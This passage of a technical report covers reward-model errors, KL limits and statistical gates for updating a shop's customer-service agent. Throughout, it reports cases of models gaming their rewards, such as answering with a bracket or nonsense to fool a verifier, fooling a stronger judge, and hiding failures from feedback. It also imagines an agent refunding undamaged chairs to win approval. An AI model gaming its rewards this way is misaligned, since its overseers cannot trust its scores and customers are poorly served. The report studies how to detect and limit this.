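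Weaker models often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger ones tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound. This comparison is between two different models, and a single agent may change less during training. But Gupta and Joshi report a similar trend within one training run on medical questions. Among the points that the weak judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% as the model learned.

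An audit may not transfer even between models of similar strength. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 on one model's biology answers and 0.382 on another's. In one case, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The shop could make this mistake if it audited replies from the deployed version and applied the results to a candidate.

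The remedy is to repeat the audit on fresh outputs. Huang and colleagues first found that GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with human ones. At each checkpoint, they then drew 1,000 training questions, generated new answers and had GPT-4o score them against the answer key. They compared these scores with the reward from the verifier used in training.

This exposed a failure that the original audit had missed. The verifier was a small language model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning had raised its precision and its recall (the share of right answers it accepts). Around step 450, the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's scores. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single bracket or long strings of nonsense, and its real performance later collapsed.

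The second judge can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that researchers used as the standard, so the shop would still need some labels from people.

### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Once the shop knows both error rates, it can adjust the rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

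corrected reward = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With the rates from the audit, an accepted reply earns 0.97/0.87, or about 1.11, and a rejected one earns about −0.03. A good reply, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time, then averages exactly 1, and a bad one averages 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting the group's average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, or divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary.

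In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.15 here. This restores the reward strength lost to random errors, which matters most when a KL penalty opposes the reward. But it enlarges false rewards as much as deserved ones, so it cannot protect against a trigger the agent has learned to use.

When random errors gave the rewards a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, the correction raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 62.2% to 68.3%. With accurate rewards, it reached 74.3%. With the natural errors of existing reward models, the correction improved Dr. GRPO's results by 0.1 to 6.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these models' false positive rates using wrong answers they had made by changing numbers or adding bugs, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

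Poor verifiers need much larger audits. To estimate J within 20% with 95% confidence, the paper's bound requires about 290 replies of each kind when J is 0.87, but about 2,400 when J is 0.3.

Another correction needs only the false negative rate, which a team can estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction helped when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when the true error rates were supplied. Neither correction has been tested on a false positive that the model could learn to trigger.

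### Stricter verifiers

A second verifier can also directly recover correct answers that the first one rejects. Huang and colleagues used a rule-based checker first and consulted a small language model only when the checker rejected an answer. Average accuracy after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. A similar system in the synthesis gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per step. Both systems address natural false negatives but add a new way for wrong answers to pass.

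The risk of false positives depends on the type of verifier. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so text in the answer can steer that reasoning, whereas a discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues found that in a training run with the discriminative xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout. This is evidence that the trained model did not learn to trick the verifier, though it comes from a single run.

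A team can also fine-tune a judge to reject known tricks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only seven studies in the synthesis tested any defence against exploitable false positives during training.

### Nine judges, about two votes

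Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

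Better ways of counting the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite another method, which models what the judges have in common and usually did better than a simple majority vote. Nobody has tested either approach in training.

The shop may do better with signals that fail for different reasons, such as a judge's opinion and the delivery date in the order records. Suppose the shop requires a reply to pass two checks. Each accepts 20% of bad replies and rejects 10% of good ones, so each has a J of 0.70. If their errors are independent, only 4% of bad replies pass both, but 19% of good ones fail at least one, and J rises to 0.77. If both checks accept the same bad replies but reject different good ones, 20% of bad replies pass and 20% of good ones fail. J then falls to 0.60, so the feedback is worse than with one check alone.

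### Waiting for the outcome

Waiting removes some errors from the feedback. A customer can rate a repair kit before opening it, but a month later, the customer can see whether the table is still scratched. The shop could therefore base the reward on whether the customer complained again, or on what the warehouse found when inspecting the returned chair.

The delay has drawbacks. If the agent trains nightly, a month-old outcome comes from a version of the agent about 30 updates old, and stale data can destabilise training. Some outcomes never arrive because the customer throws the table away or shops elsewhere.

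The shop can avoid most of the staleness by using delayed outcomes to audit the quick signal. Suppose warehouse staff inspect 200 refunded chairs and find 100 damaged and 100 undamaged. Customers had given a thumbs-up to 93 of the refunds for damaged chairs and 95 of those for undamaged ones. J is 0.93 − 0.95 = −0.02, so the thumbs-up carries practically no information about whether a refund was justified. None of the remedies in Gupta and Joshi's comparison relies on delayed outcomes, so the case for using delayed outcomes rests on this kind of reasoning and not yet on training experiments.

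### Why leaving out awkward cases is risky

When a signal remains doubtful, the shop can give it less weight. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to estimate the probability that a majority-vote label is right, then multiply the advantages by that probability. If the classifier gives a label a 70% chance of being right, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.7.

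Discarding doubtful cases can distort the feedback that remains, even though it looks safer. This happened when Cursor discarded tool calls, which let a model keep its failures out of the feedback. It can also happen when the agent can't exploit the discarding. For example, if the shop compares 100 repairs with 100 refunds, dropping every case with an unclear result could skew the comparison.

| | Repairs | Refunds |
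|---|---|---|
| Successful | 80 | 75 |
| Successful but unclear, so discarded | 40 | 0 |
| Failed | 20 | 25 |
| Success rate among the cases kept | 40 of 60, or 67% | 75 of 100, or 75% |

Repairs work better than refunds, but the filtered data make refunds look better. Customers often stay silent after a successful repair and write in after a failed one, so the filter removes mostly successful repairs.

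Staff can remove this bias by investigating a random quarter of the unclear cases and counting each result four times. Ten successes then represent all 40, and the success rate for repairs returns to 80%.

Gupta and Joshi compared weighting and discarding answers in self-training with majority votes. Their verifier was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Using it to adjust the weight of each vote still improved results, but using it to discard answers made them worse. Discarding works better when the filter is accurate. Wang and colleagues, for example, stabilised training by removing only the labels they knew to be wrong.

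### What checking costs, and what to audit

Human time is usually the scarcest resource. If one reply in five is bad, staff must read about 500 to find 100 bad ones, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. As the agent improves, bad replies become rarer, so finding 100 takes longer.

Wang and colleagues propose spending labels where a correction would change the update most. For each request they compare the advantages from the current feedback, Ã, with those that accurate labels would give, A:

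gap = √[Σ (A − Ã)²]

The sum covers all attempts at the request. With four attempts, the gap might be:

| Verifier's verdicts | True verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three good, one bad | The same | 0 |
| Three good, one bad | All four bad | 2 |
| Three good, one bad | Exactly reversed | 4 |
| All four good | All four bad | 0 |

Nobody knows the true verdicts before the audit, so Wang and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the gap from signs such as how widely the answers vary and how long they are. Obtaining labels for the 20% of problems chosen with this classifier prevented the collapse that majority-vote training otherwise suffered, while labels for a random 20% did not.

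The shop could adapt this by multiplying the predicted gap by the cost of a mistake, so that a £2,000 sofa comes before a £15 lamp. But the rule can miss a trick that always works, as the last row of the table shows. Once an agent has learned one, every reply passes and the gap can be zero even though every reply is bad. Staff would find such a trick only if they also reviewed some randomly chosen conversations.

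## How much should a policy be allowed to change?

Any check on feedback can fail to catch a trick the agent uses to earn reward, especially one that always works. The furniture shop can therefore also limit how much each round of training changes the agent, so that a faulty reward does less damage before anyone notices.

### Limits during training

The learning rate sets how far the weights move after each batch of scored conversations. It limits changes in behaviour only indirectly, because the same movement in the weights can change the agent's replies a lot or hardly at all.

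Clipping limits how far training pushes up the probability of each word in the agent's replies. The training program compares the word's new probability with the one it had when the agent wrote it, and stops encouraging a rise once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. If "refund" started at 50%, the program stops pushing it up at 60%. Its probability can still go higher, because updates for other words change the same weights. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses clipping and KL penalties separately in simplified versions of PPO and GRPO. It finds that clipping mostly stops a few very large ratios from making the updates noisy, while the penalty does more to help training reach a good policy.

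A trust region limits how far the whole policy can change in one update. Trust Region Policy Optimization, a method from 2015, maximizes estimated reward while keeping the new policy's KL divergence from the current one below a cap. A KL penalty instead reduces the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy, often the model as it was before reward training, but sets no fixed limit on how far it can move.

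### The penalty applied to two replies

Let Q be the reference policy, P the new policy and r(x) the proxy reward for output x. Training with a penalty maximises

(average of r(x) under P) − β·D(P‖Q)

where β is the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that programs usually charge the penalty word by word, as β times the difference between the word's log-probabilities under the two policies, and add the reward at the end of the reply.

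If P can be any distribution, the optimum is

P(x) = Q(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With two outputs, Z cancels out, and *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the remaining ratio:

P(refund)/P(replacement) = Q(refund)/Q(replacement) × e^([r(refund) − r(replacement)]/β)

Suppose the reference agent offers a refund half the time and a replacement the other half, and a refund earns one more point of proxy reward than a replacement. The proxy is wrong, because a replacement is worth 1.0 to the shop and its customers and a refund only 0.6.

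| Penalty weight β | Share of refunds | KL divergence from reference | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A heavier penalty reduces the damage, but no penalty weight makes the agent offer more replacements, because the direction of the shift depends only on which reply has the higher proxy reward. If the proxy had been right, the penalty would have limited the improvement just as much.

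A policy can also become much worse while staying very close to the reference. Suppose the agent tells one customer in 1,000 to ignore a wardrobe that might tip over, and training raises this to one in 100. The KL divergence is only 0.014, which is less than for a harmless shift from giving refunds in 50% of cases to 60%, so a cap that allows the change in refunds also allows the increase in dangerous advice.

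### What became of the over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of what happens when a policy is optimized against a flawed proxy, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then trained a language model against each proxy and scored its replies with the large model.

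The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the results of reward training fitted

true score = d·(a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The peak comes where ln d = a/b − 1. For invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher peaks.

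Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, because reward training produced a much larger divergence than picking the best of several replies.

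The rise and fall has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn straight from preferences, with no separate reward model. What was missing was a rule for how far a policy can safely move given the amount of feedback behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

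√(min{ln M, K})

A budget much larger than ln M therefore adds risk but no benefit. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons, M, from 1,000 to 10,000 raises ln M from 6.9 to 9.2 and the achievable gain by about 15%. At best, the theory determines the right budget to within a factor of two.

Tests of the part about data used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. The tests reweighted or selected replies from a fixed model rather than training a new one, and the labels came from a reward model. The theory assumes that each label reflects true quality, apart from random noise, so if the shop's customers consistently vote for flattery, even a million votes would not justify a larger budget.

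The claim that a penalty is no better than early stopping has fared less well. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used early stopping in all their chat experiments, and a KL penalty still raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. The difference was much larger when they trained a model on school mathematics with a small language model as the judge:

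| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, judge as reward | Accuracy, exact checker as reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

In similar runs with a smaller model, training without a limit produced stray brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. With an exact checker, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by about eight points. This helps explain why some developers, including the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

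Gradient regularisation penalises steepness instead of distance. The idea is that the reward for a trick often falls sharply if the policy changes slightly, whereas the reward for a good answer holds. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if a wrong behaviour earns a steady reward across a wide range of policies. The shop's refunds for undamaged chairs seem to be such a behaviour, since almost any wording gets a thumbs-up. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) limits direction instead, by projecting each update onto a path of learning that it treats as trustworthy.

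Changing how agents are trained may not stop them from exploiting their rewards if the proxy stays the same. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents kept doing so even with larger models, different prompts, longer histories and adjusted pressure to explore.

### Smaller changes and forgetting

Bad rewards are one reason to limit change. Another is that an agent that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Training with rewards left the old skills nearly intact, while training the model to imitate example answers weakened them, even when both methods did equally well on the new task.

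The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original policy to the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. It explained 96% in a toy experiment, in which the researchers trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and tested its memory of clothing pictures. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in that experiment, which is another reason not to rely on the learning rate as a limit.

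Reward training probably changes the policy less than imitation does because it works by raising or lowering the probability of replies the model already gives. Imitation can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to what the toy network already produced and trained it to imitate those. The network then forgot even less than it did with reward training.

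The link between KL divergence and forgetting looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less. Nobody has explained why a change in a model's behavior on a new task should damage its old skills, so a small KL divergence is encouraging but doesn't replace testing those skills.

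### Scaling back a finished update

The shop can also apply a limit after training, when it decides how much of a candidate update to accept. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned eight passages of text one after another. Each update was a small set of extra weights. If an update exceeded a budget, the program searched for the largest fraction of it that stayed within the budget, and rejected the update if even a tenth was too much.

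The experiments tested budgets based on lost accuracy on earlier passages, lost confidence, and KL divergence. The table shows the total change in accuracy over all eight passages, compared with the original model.

| Budget for each update | Summed change in accuracy | KL divergence from original (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy may fall by 7 points | +0.397 | 1.39 |
| Confidence may fall by 0.08 bits per token | +0.216 | 1.35 |
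| KL divergence up to 0.7 bits per token | +0.154 | 1.56 |
| KL divergence up to 0.5 bits per token | −0.201 | 1.46 |

The first and last models ended up about equally far from the original, but one gained an average of five points per passage and the other lost two and a half, which shows that two models at the same distance can differ in quality. The stricter KL budget also did worse than the looser one. It rejected 17 of 84 updates, while the accuracy budget scaled many back but rejected none. The individual scores are uncertain by several points because each setting had only 12 runs, and the comparison includes no run without a gate.

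A stricter kind of gate looks at the worst case instead of the average. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, set aside some past observations, called anchors, that the training program never sees. After training, the gate blends the old and candidate weights:

blend = (1 − α)·old + α·candidate

The gate tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each blend, it measures the KL divergence from the old policy at every anchor, and it accepts the largest α that keeps every anchor within the budget. The shop could include the wardrobe that might tip over as an anchor, and a large change there would block the update even if the average change were small. The gate doesn't need correct answers because it only compares two policies.

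The only experiment is small. A simple linear model learned to recognise six activities using data from smartphones carried by volunteers and received updates from five groups of people in turn. The budget was 0.05, and each result is the average of three runs.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Also train on stored examples | 93.17% | 0.85 |
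| Anchor gate | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| Freeze after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

The gate eliminated measured forgetting, but it also removed more than half of the accuracy the model would have gained over the frozen version. Losing 4.6 points of accuracy to prevent one point of forgetting is worthwhile only if the protected cases matter far more than the rest. A tighter budget of 0.02 lowered accuracy to 86.17% without reducing forgetting any further.

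The word "certified" in the title applies only to the anchors, which are the cases the gate checks. To extend the result to other cases, the shop would need to know how far any case can lie from its nearest anchor and how quickly the divergence can change in between. Ariq and Shahid did not estimate either. The gate also limits changes to bad behaviour as much as to good behaviour. If refunds for undamaged chairs were among the anchors, it would resist the update that corrects them, so staff need a way to authorise exceptions.

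### How small changes add up

Limiting how much each update can change a policy does not limit the total change over many updates. Suppose each task has a single step and earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the KL divergence between the policies before and after an update is at most κ in every situation, Pinsker's inequality limits the resulting change in average reward to √(κ/2). For κ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.158.

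The limits for successive updates add up. After six updates, the average reward could have changed by up to 0.95. After seven, the limit is 1.11, which rules nothing out because the reward can't change by more than 1. An agent updated every night would reach that point in a week. For tasks with H steps, the limit per update becomes √(Hκ/2). With ten steps it is 0.5, so the total reaches 1 after two updates.

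This is a worst case, and real updates often partly cancel out. But biased feedback pushes every update the same way. In the earlier example, the refund rate climbs from 50% to 90% in four equal steps. If only refunds earn a reward, the average reward changes by 0.40, while the four limits add up to 0.45.

Adding up the KL divergences themselves doesn't solve the problem, because the sum can be too low or too high. In the refund example, they sum to 0.10, below the total distance of 0.37. In Hoy and Celik's run with the accuracy budget, the divergences of the last seven updates summed to about 2.08 bits, but the final model was only 1.39 bits from the original.

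The shop should therefore measure the total change directly, by comparing each candidate with the same saved version. If the divergence from that version stays below 0.05 in every situation, the reward limit stays at 0.158 after any number of updates. Separate budgets alone would give the same guarantee for a year of nightly updates only if each update's divergence stayed below about 0.0000004. The drawback of a cumulative budget is that it also caps improvement at 0.158.

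### Which version to measure from

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) observed that as a policy improves and moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty for that distance can come to dominate the reward, and the updates shrink. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that training can stall after a few hundred steps for this reason.

A weak penalty, by contrast, may not stop training from temporarily suppressing the best reply. Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the original model gives the best reply at least one time in six, but training makes that reply extremely rare before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. This can happen when a common, decent reply gains probability faster than a rarer, excellent one. A fixed penalty weak enough to let the policy become nearly optimal did not prevent the drop, and learning took exponentially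 longer.

Their remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy periodically. Each round can then have a strong penalty while the gains accumulate across rounds. They proved that this keeps the best replies available in simplified models that adjust only the final layer over fixed features. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, resets raised one small model's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made no real difference to another model already at 82.5%.

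Resets also remove the cap on total change. If training reaches the optimum in every round, then after t rounds the policy is proportional to

Q(x)·e^(t·r(x)/β)

This is the same optimum as for a single round with the penalty weight divided by t. In the refund example, ten rounds of optimizing the flawed proxy at β = 2 lead to the same 99% refunds that the table gives for one round at β = 0.2, only more slowly.

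The extra time is useful if the shop spends it checking the reward. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total movement into k rounds, with a proxy retrained on fresh human judgments each time, would raise the final true score by b·d·ln k. They assumed that the proxies are equally good in every round and that the distances add up across rounds, and they did not test the result. Resetting the reference while keeping the old reward brings no such benefit.

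| Reference for measuring change | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch version | Total drift since launch | Whether the drift is good or bad; a sudden reversal back towards launch behaviour |
| Previous version | A sudden jump | Slow drift in one direction |
| Version from the last reset | Drift since that reset | Any fault already present at the reset |

Training and measurement can use different reference versions. Ariq and Shahid recommend tracking drift from both the previous version and a stable one, along with performance on past tasks. The shop could reset the training reference every month and still measure every candidate against the launch version. When the cumulative budget runs out, staff would have to decide whether the current agent is good enough to become the new standard. If the shop reset that standard automatically, an agent that had learned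 to refund undamaged chairs would show no drift after the reset.

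## How should an update be tested before it goes live?

A cap on KL divergence limits how far a candidate can move from the old version, but a candidate within the cap can still be worse. The furniture shop has to compare the two versions on real cases to find out whether the candidate is worse. Luck affects the comparison, so the shop should decide in advance how much evidence it needs.

### One candidate, one test

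*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an algorithm for this decision. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable risk of error δ, such as 5%. The algorithm returns a new policy only if the data show, with at most that risk of error, that the policy meets the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

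The program uses a fifth of its recorded episodes to search for a candidate policy and keeps the rest to test it. If it tested two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. A search may consider thousands of policies, so the program tests only the final candidate.

The test can use episodes that the old policy produced. Suppose the deployed agent offers refunds half the time and replacements otherwise, while the candidate would offer refunds 90% of the time. Each past refund counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each past replacement 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The weighted average of the results estimates how well the candidate would have done. The program subtracts an allowance for chance, and the candidate passes if the resulting lower bound is at least the required minimum.

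Thomas and colleagues tried three ways to calculate that allowance. A concentration inequality needs no extra assumptions but is very cautious. A t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, and a bootstrap estimates its spread by redrawing the data many times. One test was a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With the inequality, the first improvement passed after 900 episodes, or 400 with a more careful search. With the bootstrap, as few as 50 were enough in some tests. Wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% throughout, against a permitted 5%.

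The weighting works best for short tasks because the ratios multiply across steps. If the ratio is 1.8 at each of ten steps, a single conversation counts 357 times, and the result depends mostly on a few such conversations. For an agent that takes many steps, running both versions on new cases is usually more practical.

### The terms of the test

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, describe a gate of this kind for robots that keep learning. Before the test, the operator fixes the candidate, the versions to compare it with, the margins and the number of cases. Suppose the shop has trained a candidate to deal with scratched tables, and the agent can already handle late deliveries and missing parts. The shop might set these terms:

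- On scratched tables, the candidate must succeed at least 5 percentage points more often than the deployed version.
- On late deliveries, it may succeed at most 5 points less often than a stored reference version.
- The same limit applies to missing parts.

The candidate and the older version both handle each test case. The result is +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the older version does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average of these results estimates the candidate's gain, and the gate calculates a confidence interval around that average.

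The gate accepts the candidate if the lower end of every interval meets its threshold, and rejects it if the upper end of any interval is below its threshold. Otherwise, the evidence is too weak to decide, so the gate defers and the deployed version stays in place.

The test cases have to be new and come from the real setting. In a separate experiment, Ma and Wu used a simplified simulator to choose actions. After 256 tries, the simulator overestimated the success rate of the chosen action by 41 percentage points on average. Drawing new cases from the same simulator for each try did not help, because the simulator was wrong. The shop could therefore use simulated customers to choose a candidate update, but it should not rely on them to approve it.

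### Why one method needs 4,229 pairs and another 117

If the candidate handles late deliveries exactly as before, every pair scores 0, but the shop still needs enough pairs to rule out a fall of more than 5 points. With three comparisons and a total error allowance of 5%, Ma and Wu give the first attempt an allowance α of 0.0304.

One way to calculate the interval is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each result lies between −1 and 1. With m comparisons and n pairs in each, the interval extends on either side of the average by

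r = √(2 ln(2m/α) / n)

The average is 0, so the lower end is −r, and the skill passes once r is at most 0.05:

n ≥ 2 ln(6/0.0304) / 0.05² = 2 × 5.285 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 4,229

Two versions and three comparisons bring the total to 25,374 conversations.

A paired binomial bound instead counts the candidate's wins and losses separately. Each comparison then has four limits, an upper and a lower one for each count, so each limit gets an error allowance of β = α/(4m) = 0.0304/12 = 0.00253. If the candidate really lost 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no losses in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. The skill passes once that chance is no more than β:

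n ≥ ln(0.00253) / ln(0.95) = 5.978 / 0.0513, which rounds up to 117

Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that swing between −1 and 1 even when the test shows no swings, so the binomial bound is tighter in that case.

The figure of 117 is a best case. By the same method, a single loss with no wins raises it to 161, and if each version wins 10% of the pairs, it rises to roughly 1,200. This matters for language agents because they often answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so even an agent compared with an identical copy of itself can win some pairs and lose others.

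Proving an improvement is even harder. To prove a gain of 5 points with 333 pairs, the candidate would have to win about 37 pairs and lose none, an observed gain of 11 points.

### Sharing the risk among many attempts

Thomas and colleagues' guarantee applies to each round separately. If the chance of a bad approval is at most δ in each round, the chance of at least one over k rounds can be as high as k times δ. At 5% a round, that limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so the guarantee is worthless. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper, which gave the limit as 2δ.

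Ma and Wu avoid this growth by giving attempt t a shrinking share of the total:

α(t) = 6δ / (π²t²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ. The table shows how many pairs per comparison an unchanged skill would need at different attempts, with δ at 5% and three comparisons.

| Attempt | Error share | Hoeffding bound | Paired binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 4,229 | 117 |
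| 2 | 0.76% | 5,338 | 144 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 7,913 | 207 |
| 365 | 0.00002% | 13,668 | 347 |

After a year of nightly attempts, the required number of cases has only about tripled. With this increase, the chance that the gate ever approves a candidate that breaks the terms stays below 5%, as long as the cases are independent and the mix of cases for each skill does not change.

Giving each attempt a small share of the allowed error makes real improvements harder to confirm, though. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated how often their test would detect a gain of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, with at most 512 observations. It would detect the gain 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level their schedule gives the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test could not exceed 14.6% at that stricter level.

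### What a careful gate can miss

Ma and Wu tested their gate on a simulated robot that pushes objects a set distance. The robot started with two tasks, and eight more arrived one at a time. Each new task brought four candidate updates, and a gate could use up to 2,000 trial runs to check the one selected. The table gives results over 32 repetitions.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Adopted updates that broke the terms | Opportunities missed | Final success |
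|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% |
| Adopt all, training only on the new task | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Adopt all, also training on old examples (replay) | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Adopt if a learned simulator approves | 87.1% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 98.4% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | – | 100% | 31.4% |
| Paired binomial gate | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

An opportunity is a round in which at least one of the four candidates truly meets the terms. The gate misses the opportunity if it adopts none of the candidates that do. Counting by round matters because an agent can adopt only one candidate at a time. If all four meet the terms and the gate adopts one, it has not missed an opportunity, even though the other three go unused.

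The paired gate adopted about three of the eight updates in each run, and Ma and Wu's formulas show why it stopped there. Each adopted update adds a skill to protect. After three adoptions, the gate has to make six comparisons, and 2,000 trial runs provide only 166 pairs for each. A fourth adoption would need 185 pairs per comparison, even if no old skill had changed, so the gate has to defer every later update, however good it is.

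When Ma and Wu gave every gate the same sequence of updates, the paired gate missed 152 of 233 opportunities with 2,000 trial runs per update, but only 4 with 20,000. In both cases, it adopted no update that broke the terms.

A gate can have a perfect safety record and still waste most of the chances to learn. In the simulator, the Hoeffding gate made no bad approvals only because it rejected every update. Replay did much better, and its 15 violations were all updates that gained less than 5 points without harming old skills.

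But the simulator made replay unusually safe. The examples were accurate, the replay store had room for all of them, and each task required only one simple action. In the furniture shop, replaying old conversations would include those in which the agent earned five stars by refunding undamaged chairs. The simulator also favoured the paired gate, because one of the four candidates always left old behaviour exactly as it was. A language-model update rarely leaves old behaviour unchanged, so the gate would probably need many more pairs.

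### Reusing the test cases

Fresh cases are expensive, so the shop may want to test every candidate on the same 200 conversations. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues study the risk of doing this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Each result reveals something about those cases, and a developer who uses the results to design later candidates gradually fits the agent to them.

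Thomas and colleagues had to decide whether to reuse test data when they ran their algorithm repeatedly. They recommend keeping the data after the algorithm adopts a new policy, because more data lets it find improvements sooner. Their theory covers only a version that discards the data at each adoption, but they argue that the bias from keeping it is small.

Reusing a small test set to choose updates can push the final score well above accuracy on new questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the best of four rewrites replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. With 16 reused questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

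Part of the gap comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores, which favours candidates that scored well by chance. In another test, the model began with an instruction that already worked well. With 16 questions, the loops' scores rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and did not change on the other.

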